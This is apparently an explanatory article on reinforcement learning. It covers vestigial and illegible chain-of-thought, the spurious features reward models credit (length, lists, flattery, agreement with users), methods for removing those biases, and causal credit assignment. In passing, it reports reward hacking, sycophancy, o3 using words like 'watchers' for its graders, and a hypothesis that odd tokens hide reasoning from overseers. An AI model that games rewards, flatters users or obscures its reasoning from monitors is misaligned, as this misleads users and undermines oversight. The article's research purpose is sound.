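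It is easier to measure how much of a model's reasoning is now unnecessary. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut each reasoning trace short at every point and measured how much the probability of the model's answer differed from its probability with the full trace. An average difference near zero means that the model would have given that answer anyway. The average difference fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

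On the tasks where reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. Much of the useless text therefore appeared on tasks that had never required written reasoning. Even on a hard problem, a model might write more than it needs. Biddulph gives the example of a model that writes out 20 steps of a proof when it could do five of them in each forward pass.

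Large models show a similar pattern, writing reasoning steps that do not affect their answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and could often read the final answer from the network's internal activity long before it appeared in the text. Ending the reasoning early cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and up to 30% on harder science questions, with similar accuracy. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that useless steps also occur before the end, often interleaved with steps that affect the answer.

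### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some reasoning traces contain nonsense phrases, random words or a mixture of scripts. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found this often in DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and in Alibaba's QwQ. These models still wrote coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was easier to read. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

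Jose cut off the reasoning at a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text contributes to performance and is not a pure superstition.

The result is strong evidence that some of the text after the cut is useful, but weaker evidence that the strange words have any effect. Cutting off a trace can also remove later readable steps, and it leaves the model fewer tokens to compute with. Since illegible reasoning is more common on hard questions, the cuts may have fallen mostly where reasoning matters most. Cutting equally long passages from readable traces on equally hard questions would show how much of the loss comes from shortening the trace.

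In a comment written before the paper came out, Jose took the view that the odd tokens have become indirectly useful, perhaps because each one gives the network another forward pass, though they are not part of the reasoning. On this view, a habit could start as a superstition and acquire a function later. The model would then depend on having some text there, whatever it says.

### "Illusions illusions marinade"

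The best-known odd words come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One of its traces includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat "disclaim" or "vantage" ten times or more. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sets out six possible causes, which may act together. Four of them make predictions that researchers could test by changing the traces:

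| Explanation | How the words arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | The words take on new meanings that help the model solve problems | Removing them greatly reduces accuracy |
| Superstition | The words happened to occur in successful attempts | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| Clearing the context | Filler pushes a failed line of thought further into the past | Removing it does some harm; it comes in long blocks |
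| Drift | Nothing holds the model to ordinary language | Penalising strange language costs no performance |

1a3orn illustrates superstition with an athlete who wins several games in red socks and then always wears them to important games. Similarly, a language model might stumble and repeat a word just after some good reasoning in a few successful attempts. Training that rewards the whole answer would then reinforce the repetition along with the reasoning.

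The fifth explanation is that the model is hiding its thoughts from overseers. If so, it should use the odd words more often when it has something to hide. But 1a3orn cites figures showing that "marinade" is more common in o3's traces when the model is solving science puzzles (8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text) than in tests of its alignment (6,943 times). The sixth explanation is that two learned habits interfere with each other, which should happen mainly on unusual questions.

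DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, and performance got slightly worse, according to a commenter quoting DeepSeek's report on the model. If the language mixing came from drift alone, discouraging it should not have hurt performance. However, mixing Chinese with English is a different habit from repeating the word "illusions" and may have a different cause.

Another commenter quotes a report by Meta, whose developers could observe their own model during training. They found that gibberish typically led to lower rewards and declined at the start of reinforcement learning, but could increase later when successful attempts happened to contain it. A superstition should develop this way if chance gives a rare phrase an early advantage, but the same pattern would appear if the gibberish had begun to help.

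There is better evidence that some of o3's other words are useful shorthand. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined copies of the model saved at different points in training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the scenario. A word whose use becomes more specific over training probably carries information.

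The same study separately lists "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as words that sometimes appear when o3's reasoning degenerates, so o3's strange vocabulary probably has more than one origin. Superstition or drift explains the long repetitions better than shorthand does, because repeating "illusions" a tenth time seems unlikely to add meaning. The repetitions might still be useful for clearing the context, however. 1a3orn points to a trace in which o3 repeated itself at length, wrote that it was going insane, and then stepped back and reached a decision.

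### Penalising length

A useless passage can persist because it doesn't reduce the model's reward. Developers can discourage such passages by rewarding shorter answers more, and many have another reason to do so because every token takes computing power.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026) tested one such penalty on Qwen3-4B, using 2,400 mathematics problems and groups of eight answers. The reward was

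*R* = accuracy × (1 − α × *S*(*z*)).

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns nothing, even if it is short. α sets the strength of the length penalty. *z* measures how much longer an answer is than the average correct answer in its group, in standard deviations, and *S* converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.80 if it is of average length, 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer, and 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter.

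A length penalty lets training keep discouraging useless text on problems that the model has already mastered. When all eight answers in a group are correct, they would otherwise receive identical rewards, and training on them would not change any of the model's habits. The penalty gives the shorter answers higher rewards.

There is little pressure to drop a brief habit, however. If the lengths of correct answers have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, a useless ten-token phrase lowers the reward by about 0.005, while getting the answer right raises it by roughly 0.8. Long detours should therefore shrink well before stock phrases do, and a stray word such as "goblin" would hardly be affected.

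In discussing the post, Biddulph accepts that a length penalty would probably fix vestigial reasoning, but advises against it, partly because the model might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Biddulph also argues that an overseer can still learn from useless text. With a strong enough penalty, the loan model would probably write no reasoning at all, whereas its existing traces give some idea of what it used to consider when given that kind of application. Biddulph compares the traces to fossils, which biologists can learn from even though they do not match living animals.

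The loan experiment partly supports this objection. An overseer who read only one trace would learn nothing about the rule and might wrongly conclude that the model based its decisions on income. Comparing traces for matched applicants would reveal that the model called the same shortfall minor for Canadians and serious for Americans.

People who oversee models have a practical reason to keep such text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could undermine this monitoring.

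Shorter reasoning is not always less informative, though. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed the answer, models trained with a stronger length penalty were more likely to say in their traces that they had relied on it. Short traces may be more honest to begin with, which could explain part of the increase, but about 59% of it remained after the researchers controlled for length, and they could not explain that remainder. An earlier study had found the opposite, apparently because it counted any mention of the hint, even when the model then dismissed it.

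The penalty may have made the model less accurate on another task. The researchers asked it to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training with the penalty, it was right 94% of the time, usually after checking word by word. Afterward, it was right 84% of the time, and half of its mistakes came from checking whole paragraphs at once. With 100 attempts per model, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

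*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several ways of controlling length and found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate length. A length penalty applies to useful and useless text alike, so past some point it removes both.

### What outsiders can establish

A person with access only to a model's outputs can show that a word is far more common there than in human writing, appears more often under certain instructions, or increased between versions. If the model's weights are public, outsiders can also edit a trace and see whether the answer changes. They still cannot tell whether reward followed the habit in training, or whether the habit existed before reinforcement learning.

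A user could have tried each of ChatGPT's personalities and found that it mentioned goblins most often with the Nerdy personality. The user would probably have concluded that instructions to be playful produce playful metaphors. Only OpenAI could check the rewards and see that they also favoured creatures. A user who saw a goblin in GPT-5.5's output would have had even less evidence, because OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality.

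Testing what a habit does now doesn't reveal how it began. As 1a3orn points out, odd words might start as accidents, turn out to help the model get unstuck, and eventually become part of its reasoning. Testing the model with those words removed would then miss their superstitious origin. A model can also stop needing reasoning that it once needed, in which case the same test would wrongly suggest a superstitious origin.

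Normal-looking text is just as hard to interpret. Claude's readable traces could mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce gibberish, or that Anthropic trained the traces to be readable. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay suspected the latter, and also said users might be seeing edited versions.

With copies of a model saved during training, outsiders could see when a habit appeared, as OpenAI did with "watchers". To find out whether the habit coincided with reward, they would also need the answers the model gave during training and the score each one received.

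## Reward models that credit incidental features

In RLHF, a useless habit can earn real reward because of a mistake in the reward model. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer, the reward model can predict their choices partly by giving long answers higher scores. The language model trained on those scores then earns more reward for longer answers.

The language model's habit is reward hacking rather than superstition under the imposed-action test, because making it write more would raise its score. The error happened a stage earlier, when the reward model credited a feature that only accompanied good answers. People made the same error when they credited a useless drug after looking through patient records. The reward that favoured ChatGPT's goblins may also have had this flaw.

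### Two answers and a numbered list

Most reward models turn a difference in scores into a predicted preference with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(first score − second score))).

Suppose someone asks about the health benefits of exercise. One answer is accurate and uses a numbered list, and the other is inaccurate and in prose. A very simple reward model gives *u* points for accuracy and *v* points for a list, so the first answer leads by *u* + *v*. If every training pair follows this pattern, only the sum matters:

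| *u* (accuracy) | *v* (list) | Predicted preference for the accurate list over inaccurate prose | Predicted preference for accurate prose over an inaccurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

The training data fit all three rows equally well. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same ambiguity arises for any incidental feature that correlates perfectly with quality. Training that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally and arrives at the middle row. Adding a list then raises an answer's score as much as correcting its facts does, and a language model can usually add a list more easily.

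The correlation need not be perfect if quality is hard for the network to detect. As Liu and colleagues point out, when 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, such a model would score the longer answer ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher. That is a sound prediction about answers people have already written and compared, but it becomes a mistake when developers use it as a reward, because the language model can then make its answers longer without making them better.

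### High accuracy and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots, for which they knew the true reward. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of recorded attempts, trained a network to predict the labels, and then trained a robot on the network's scores.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
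|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the failing robots than for the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the robots' training. In the recorded reaching attempts, fast arm movement correlated with slightly higher reward, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network rewarded movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

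Testing on new pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs contained the same coincidences. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5% accuracy. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the network needed.

Missing information lowered performance even more. When the network could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. A reward model for text lacks information in a similar way if people prefer an answer because it is true and the network cannot check the facts.

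### How much of the reward was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, then grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

| Preference data | Average tokens before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length |
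|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The last two columns show how a reward model can exaggerate a slight tendency. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only a little more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when wrong.

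Balancing the WebGPT data so that long answers won no more often than short ones removed the correlation between length and reward. However, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. For the conversation data, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judge may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time. Apparently, training for length also improved the answers in some other way.

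### Changing a feature and little else

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward does not prove that a reward model gives credit for length itself. A more direct test is to change the feature and score the answer again. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but the model may also correct spelling or alter the tone, and the new score will reflect those changes too.

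Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting each answer twice, first to reverse the feature and then to restore it. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so any correction the rewriter always makes appears in both.

They tested the method on a feature that should not matter: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The scores for one review were as follows:

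| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel costs 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

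The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the change, and that they add to the score separately from the feature. The first assumption is reasonable for spelling but more doubtful for length, because a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. One model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than that comparison indicated, and may have started to penalise complexity instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also argues that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate. It cites findings that scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the relationship flattens beyond about 100 tokens.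 If a reward model mainly credits information, a policy that learns to write at length has picked up a trait that accompanies the rewarded one but does not itself earn the reward.

Other researchers try to make the edits themselves more precise. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed substitution rules instead of free rewriting, and rejects any edited math answer whose numbers have changed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether a feature applies to an answer, then directs the rewriter to the relevant passage.

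### Which features reward models overvalue

A reward model that favours a feature may be matching human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with human judges. It used double rewrites to create 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same public data scored it.

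Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

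The training data may explain some of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, another slight tendency that training could have magnified. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

Newer reward models still make such errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five and found a statistically significant preference for agreement with the user in all of them, although the four recent ones did much better than the older one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts that contained a misconception. For a substantial share of the prompts, the agreeing answers received higher rewards on average. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward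 models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of reward hacking and found severe failures on some of them.

Some reward models write out their reasons before they choose, so researchers can check whether those reasons are sound. *R-Align* (2026) used another language model to assess them. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the rate of correct choices with unsound reasons was 59.0% for one reward model and 40.0% for another. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a reward model has learned what makes an answer good.

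### Mixing answers across prompts

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues keep the reward model's original training pairs and add new ones that include answers written for other prompts. They label an answer written for the given prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and they label two answers written for other prompts as a tie.

In the exercise example, one new pair might set accurate prose about exercise against a numbered list about cooking pasta. The prose has to win, so training raises *u* and lowers *v*. Another pair might set the pasta list against prose about tax. Neither is of any use to someone asking about exercise, so accuracy drops out and the list leads by *v*. The loss for a tie is

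−½ × [log P(first preferred) + log P(second preferred)],

which is 0.95 when *v* is 1.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when *v* is 0. Training on such ties therefore removes the credit for lists, and nobody has to identify lists as a problem first.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and expanded them to 2.4 million, keeping only new pairs that their original reward model misjudged. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult conversations but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 under the original. Its win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the other rule.

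Singhal and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of this, which cut the correlation between score and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that mixing answers works. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has the same aim and uses a measure of how well an answer matches its prompt as an extra training signal, which improved accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%.

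The method assumes that even the losing answer to a prompt is acceptable, since it treats that answer as better than any answer to a different prompt. It also assumes that the incidental feature is visible in the answer alone. This is true of length and lists, but not of agreement with the user, which depends on what the user said. An answer about pasta neither agrees nor disagrees with an opinion about modern art, so mixing in answers to other prompts should do little to reduce sycophancy, except for stock phrases of praise.

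### Training on altered answers

Developers can also create pairs by rewriting existing answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the label. In the example, this produces pairs in which accurate prose beats an inaccurate list, and training on them lowers *v*.

Further training on such pairs reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The method can overcorrect because every new pair pushes *v* down, even when *v* is already zero. A reward model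 could also learn to mark down the rewriter's style, since only the losing answers were rewritten.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that alters the causes of quality instead. A language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. For example, it might pair an accurate list with the same list with errors added. The two scores then differ only by *u*, so training on the pair makes the reward model credit accuracy but not the list format. Crome also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties, which pushes *v* towards zero. Because rewritten answers win some pairs and lose others, the rewriter's style predicts the winner less reliably.

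The researchers trained three versions of a 9-billion-parameter reward model and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Mixed prompts | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better than mixed prompts on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. Its advantage was less consistent in other settings, where it sometimes did a few points worse on chat.

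Some of the improvement could come from knowledge that the rewriting model passes on. With a weaker rewriter, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, still above the 82.5% for mixed prompts. The method also depends on the language model choosing the right attributes. The supporting theorem assumes perfect rewrites, in which improving one attribute doesn't change incidental features, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that making an answer clearer can change its length. They use the unrelated questions partly to correct for such changes.

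### Requiring equal scores

A third approach, which doesn't require rewriting answers, adds a penalty when scores differ between answers with and without a chosen feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and not only averages. For length, they sort answers into bands and compare every pair of bands.

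To test it, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones. They trained language models on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6% when it compared all answers together, and to 19.8% when it compared winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The language models had already learned the phrase by imitating the winning answers, so the reward model was not its only source.

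The exercise example shows why it matters which answers are compared. Let *u* be the reward for accuracy and *v* the reward for including a list. Suppose the accurate answer has the list in 80% of pairs and the inaccurate answer has it in the other 20%. Answers with lists then score 0.8*u* + *v* on average, and answers without lists score 0.2*u*. Making these averages equal requires *v* = −0.6*u*, which penalises lists because they usually appeared in accurate answers. If only the winning answers are compared, all of which are accurate, the averages are *u* + *v* with a list and *u* without one, so making them equal correctly gives *v* = 0.

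In practice, the narrower comparison sometimes did worse. In a test where the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the broader comparison raised it to 88.4%.

Wang and colleagues note that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to ignore a feature. A reward model could overvalue lists on some prompts and undervalue them on others while the overall distributions matched. Someone also has to choose the feature. *UNMASK* (2026) helps with this by searching preference data automatically, and it rediscovered length and formatting without being told to look for them. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a method can recover the factors that matter without measuring the incidental ones,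 provided the data arise in the way they assume.

### Biases that move

Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can shift optimization pressure to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which flattery and excess length occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal activity. A policy trained to exploit one also increased the other.

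Features whose internal representations overlap with that of quality are hard to remove from a reward model. *One Bias After Another* places sycophancy in this group, because its internal direction is aligned with the reward direction and simple linear corrections do not work well. *HARVE* removes several directions at once from the reward model's final layer, without retraining the model. The paper reports better resistance to reward hacking across eight reward models, with no loss of general ability.

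Much of the evidence for these remedies is accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, and the reward models in the robot experiments did well on that kind of test. Liu et al. and Srivastava et al. also used a more demanding test, in which the reward model chooses the best of several answers. But this only selects among answers the language model already gives, while reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers that are in neither the original pairs nor the altered ones.

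## Testing for cause and assigning credit by it

Even with a perfect reward model, training can strengthen behaviour that coincides with reward without causing it. A developer who suspects this can test for it by changing the behaviour and measuring the reward, or by changing the reward and checking whether the agent acts differently.

### Changing the behaviour

The most direct test is to force or forbid the behaviour at random on each trial and compare the average rewards, as in the coin-toss test that showed the humming machine's button was useless.

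Rats seem to treat their own actions as this kind of intervention. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. The rats later searched for food when they heard the noise, but searched less when they had caused it by pressing a lever. A noise the rat caused gives no information about the light.

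*Causal policy ranking* (2021) tests one decision at a time. It compares the total reward when an agent takes its usual action in a situation with the average total reward when it takes a random action there instead. In one example, the agent still succeeds when it acts randomly in all the situations that matter little.

Forcing an agent out of its routine can make a useless habit look useful. The loan model became less accurate when it had to begin with its recommendation, and Biddulph blamed the unfamiliar format. The test can also miss a real cause if the agent has a backup. Suppose an agent picks up two keys, either of which opens the door. Forbidding one key at a time never changes the reward, even though the agent needs at least one.

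For a reasoning trace, the equivalent test is to delete a passage, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare its success rate with the rate when it continues from the intact trace. If the rate stays the same, the passage may have been useless, or the model may have written the same idea again. If the rate falls, the passage may have mattered, or the gap may have confused the model or left it fewer tokens to compute with. Filling the gap with irrelevant text of the same length helps separate the effect of the passage's content from the effect of its length.

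### Changing the reward

In **contingency degradation**, the experimenter adds free rewards until reward is as frequent without the behaviour as with it. Psychologists use this to test whether an animal presses a lever to get food. If it does, it should press less once food also arrives without pressing, whereas an animal that presses out of habit should carry on.

This test is unreliable for a policy gradient agent. Once the contingency is zero, so is the average update, and training doesn't tend to make the agent give up even a behaviour that used to earn reward. In Schulz's experiment, copies of a language model mostly dropped a habit that had stopped affecting their rewards, but that habit carried a penalty. The test works better on an agent that predicts rewards by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because its estimate of the behaviour's effect falls towards zero as long as it keeps trying both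 actions.

In **omission training**, the experimenter withholds reward whenever the behaviour occurs. The behaviour now makes reward less likely, so a policy gradient agent should stop producing it. If the behaviour persists, something other than reward may be maintaining it, as with the pigeons that kept pecking the lit disc.

A habit can also survive omission because the agent never tries anything else. If all eight answers in a GRPO group contain the forbidden phrase, all eight lose their reward, and the model learns nothing from the group because no answer scored better than another. If the habit does disappear, that shows only that reward can control it, since a useful behaviour would have disappeared too.

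### How many trials a test needs

Suppose reward follows 80% of forced abstentions, and a developer wants to know whether pressing raises this to 85%. With *n* forced presses and *n* forced abstentions, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20)/*n*) = √(0.2875/*n*).

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

| Trials of each kind | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a true 5-point difference |
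|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 15% |
| 400 | 2.7 | 46% |
| 900 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 1,600 | 1.3 | 96% |

The developer therefore needs about 1,800 trials in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A smaller test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the button is useless. If reward follows exactly 80% of presses and 80% of abstentions, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about ±11 points with 100 trials of each kind, which includes a 5-point effect. With 900 of each, the interval is ±3.7 points, which excludes an effect of that size.

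Watching the agent without interfering takes much longer. If the agent presses 99% of the time, the developer needs about 50,000 trials to match the precision of 1,800 forced ones, because the agent abstains in only about 500 of those 50,000. Even then, a shared cause could distort the comparison.

A simulator can greatly reduce the number of trials the test needs by running each trial twice with the same random numbers, once with a press and once without. If pressing turns some failures into successes and never the reverse, the outcomes differ in only 5% of pairs, and about 160 pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result. Each pair compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and had the same luck.

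### Looking back from the reward

Some training methods build a comparison of this kind into every update. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from an outcome and estimate how likely it is that the agent had taken each action earlier. The method multiplies each later reward by a weight for each action:

*w* = P(action | situation, outcome) / P(action | situation) − 1.

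The denominator is the policy's own probability for the action. A second network learns the numerator, called the hindsight probability, from experience.

The button agent presses 90% of the time. If its reward arrives a step later, a press preceded 720 of the 800 rewards in the table of 1,000 trials, which is also 90%. The weight is therefore 0.9/0.9 − 1 = 0 for pressing and 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0 for abstaining, so the agent's preference doesn't change. Now suppose an agent picks up a key half the time, and a door never opens without the key. If the door is open, the agent must have taken the key, so the weight is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1 for taking it and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it.

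Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. In one, an early choice determined the final reward, with random rewards in between. Hindsight weights worked best despite this noise. The researchers left open whether the method would work in larger environments.

The weight for a useless action is exactly zero only if the hindsight probability is exact. Suppose pressing has no effect, but an agent is rewarded on all four of the trials when it presses and on two of the four when it doesn't. Presses then account for 67% of the rewards, and an estimate based on these eight trials gives pressing a weight of +0.33. Chance can therefore mislead the hindsight network as it would an ordinary agent. More data would correct the estimate, but *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true hindsight probabilities change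 whenever the policy does, so developers usually train the network on only the latest experience.

The credit an action gets also depends on which outcome the method uses. Harutyunyan and colleagues' main version calculates the hindsight probability from the situation the agent was in when the reward arrived. If the screen still shows the button held down at that moment, the network can infer that the agent pressed it, so the hindsight probability is 1 and pressing gets a weight of 1/0.9 − 1 = +0.11. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, call such errors spurious contributions. They show that if every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, hindsight credit is no better than the simplest policy gradient method.

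Their alternative, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), looks back from the reward or from learned features of the rewarding object. Since the reward is the same whether or not the agent pressed the button, the button's weight returns to zero. They tested COCOA in a corridor where the agent had to pick up a key in the first step to collect a treasure 100 steps later, with apples of varying value in between. COCOA learned the task much faster than the original method, which improved only slightly on the simplest method. When an apple and the treasure had the same value, the version that used only the size of the reward did worse because it had no way to distinguish them.

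COCOA would still not protect the original button agent, because the agent's reward arrives immediately and, as Ramesh and colleagues found, COCOA assigns credit for immediate rewards in the ordinary way. They extended the hindsight weights to these rewards, which reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11 in a test with two actions, very noisy rewards and exact hindsight probabilities. But in Lunar Lander, a game where informative rewards closely follow actions, an ordinary policy gradient method with a learned baseline outperformed all the hindsight methods.

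### Taking luck out of the baseline

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary update but improve its baseline. In their example, Alice plays football badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Alice's chance of winning seemed to be 50% beforehand, so with a reward of 1 for winning, the baseline is 0.5 and everything she did, including her mistakes, gets an advantage of +0.5. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account afterwards is close to 1, so Alice's advantage is close to zero.

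A baseline can safely use information from after the action only if the action did not affect it. It can use Megan's skill, but not the number of goals Alice scored. To enforce this, Mesnard and colleagues train one network to summarise what happened and another to guess Alice's action from the summary. Training penalises the summary if it helps with the guess. Without this penalty, the baseline would predict the effects of both luck and good play, and the agent would learn nothing.

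Another test used a task with a key, apples and a door. The apples were worth 1 or 10 each, at random, so luck largely determined the total reward. An ordinary agent needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the new method learned much faster. In a simpler task with almost no noise, the new method did worse than the ordinary one because it attributed some of the agent's own success to luck.

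In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) checked whether such methods separate skill from luck. In their test, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. None of the earlier methods they examined, including the three above, correctly credited both actions.

Li and colleagues instead replay a recorded attempt with some of its actions replaced, keeping the original random outcomes wherever the replay still matches the recording. They divide the resulting change in reward among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Because the method replaces combinations of actions, it can give half the credit to picking up each of two keys when either would open the door.

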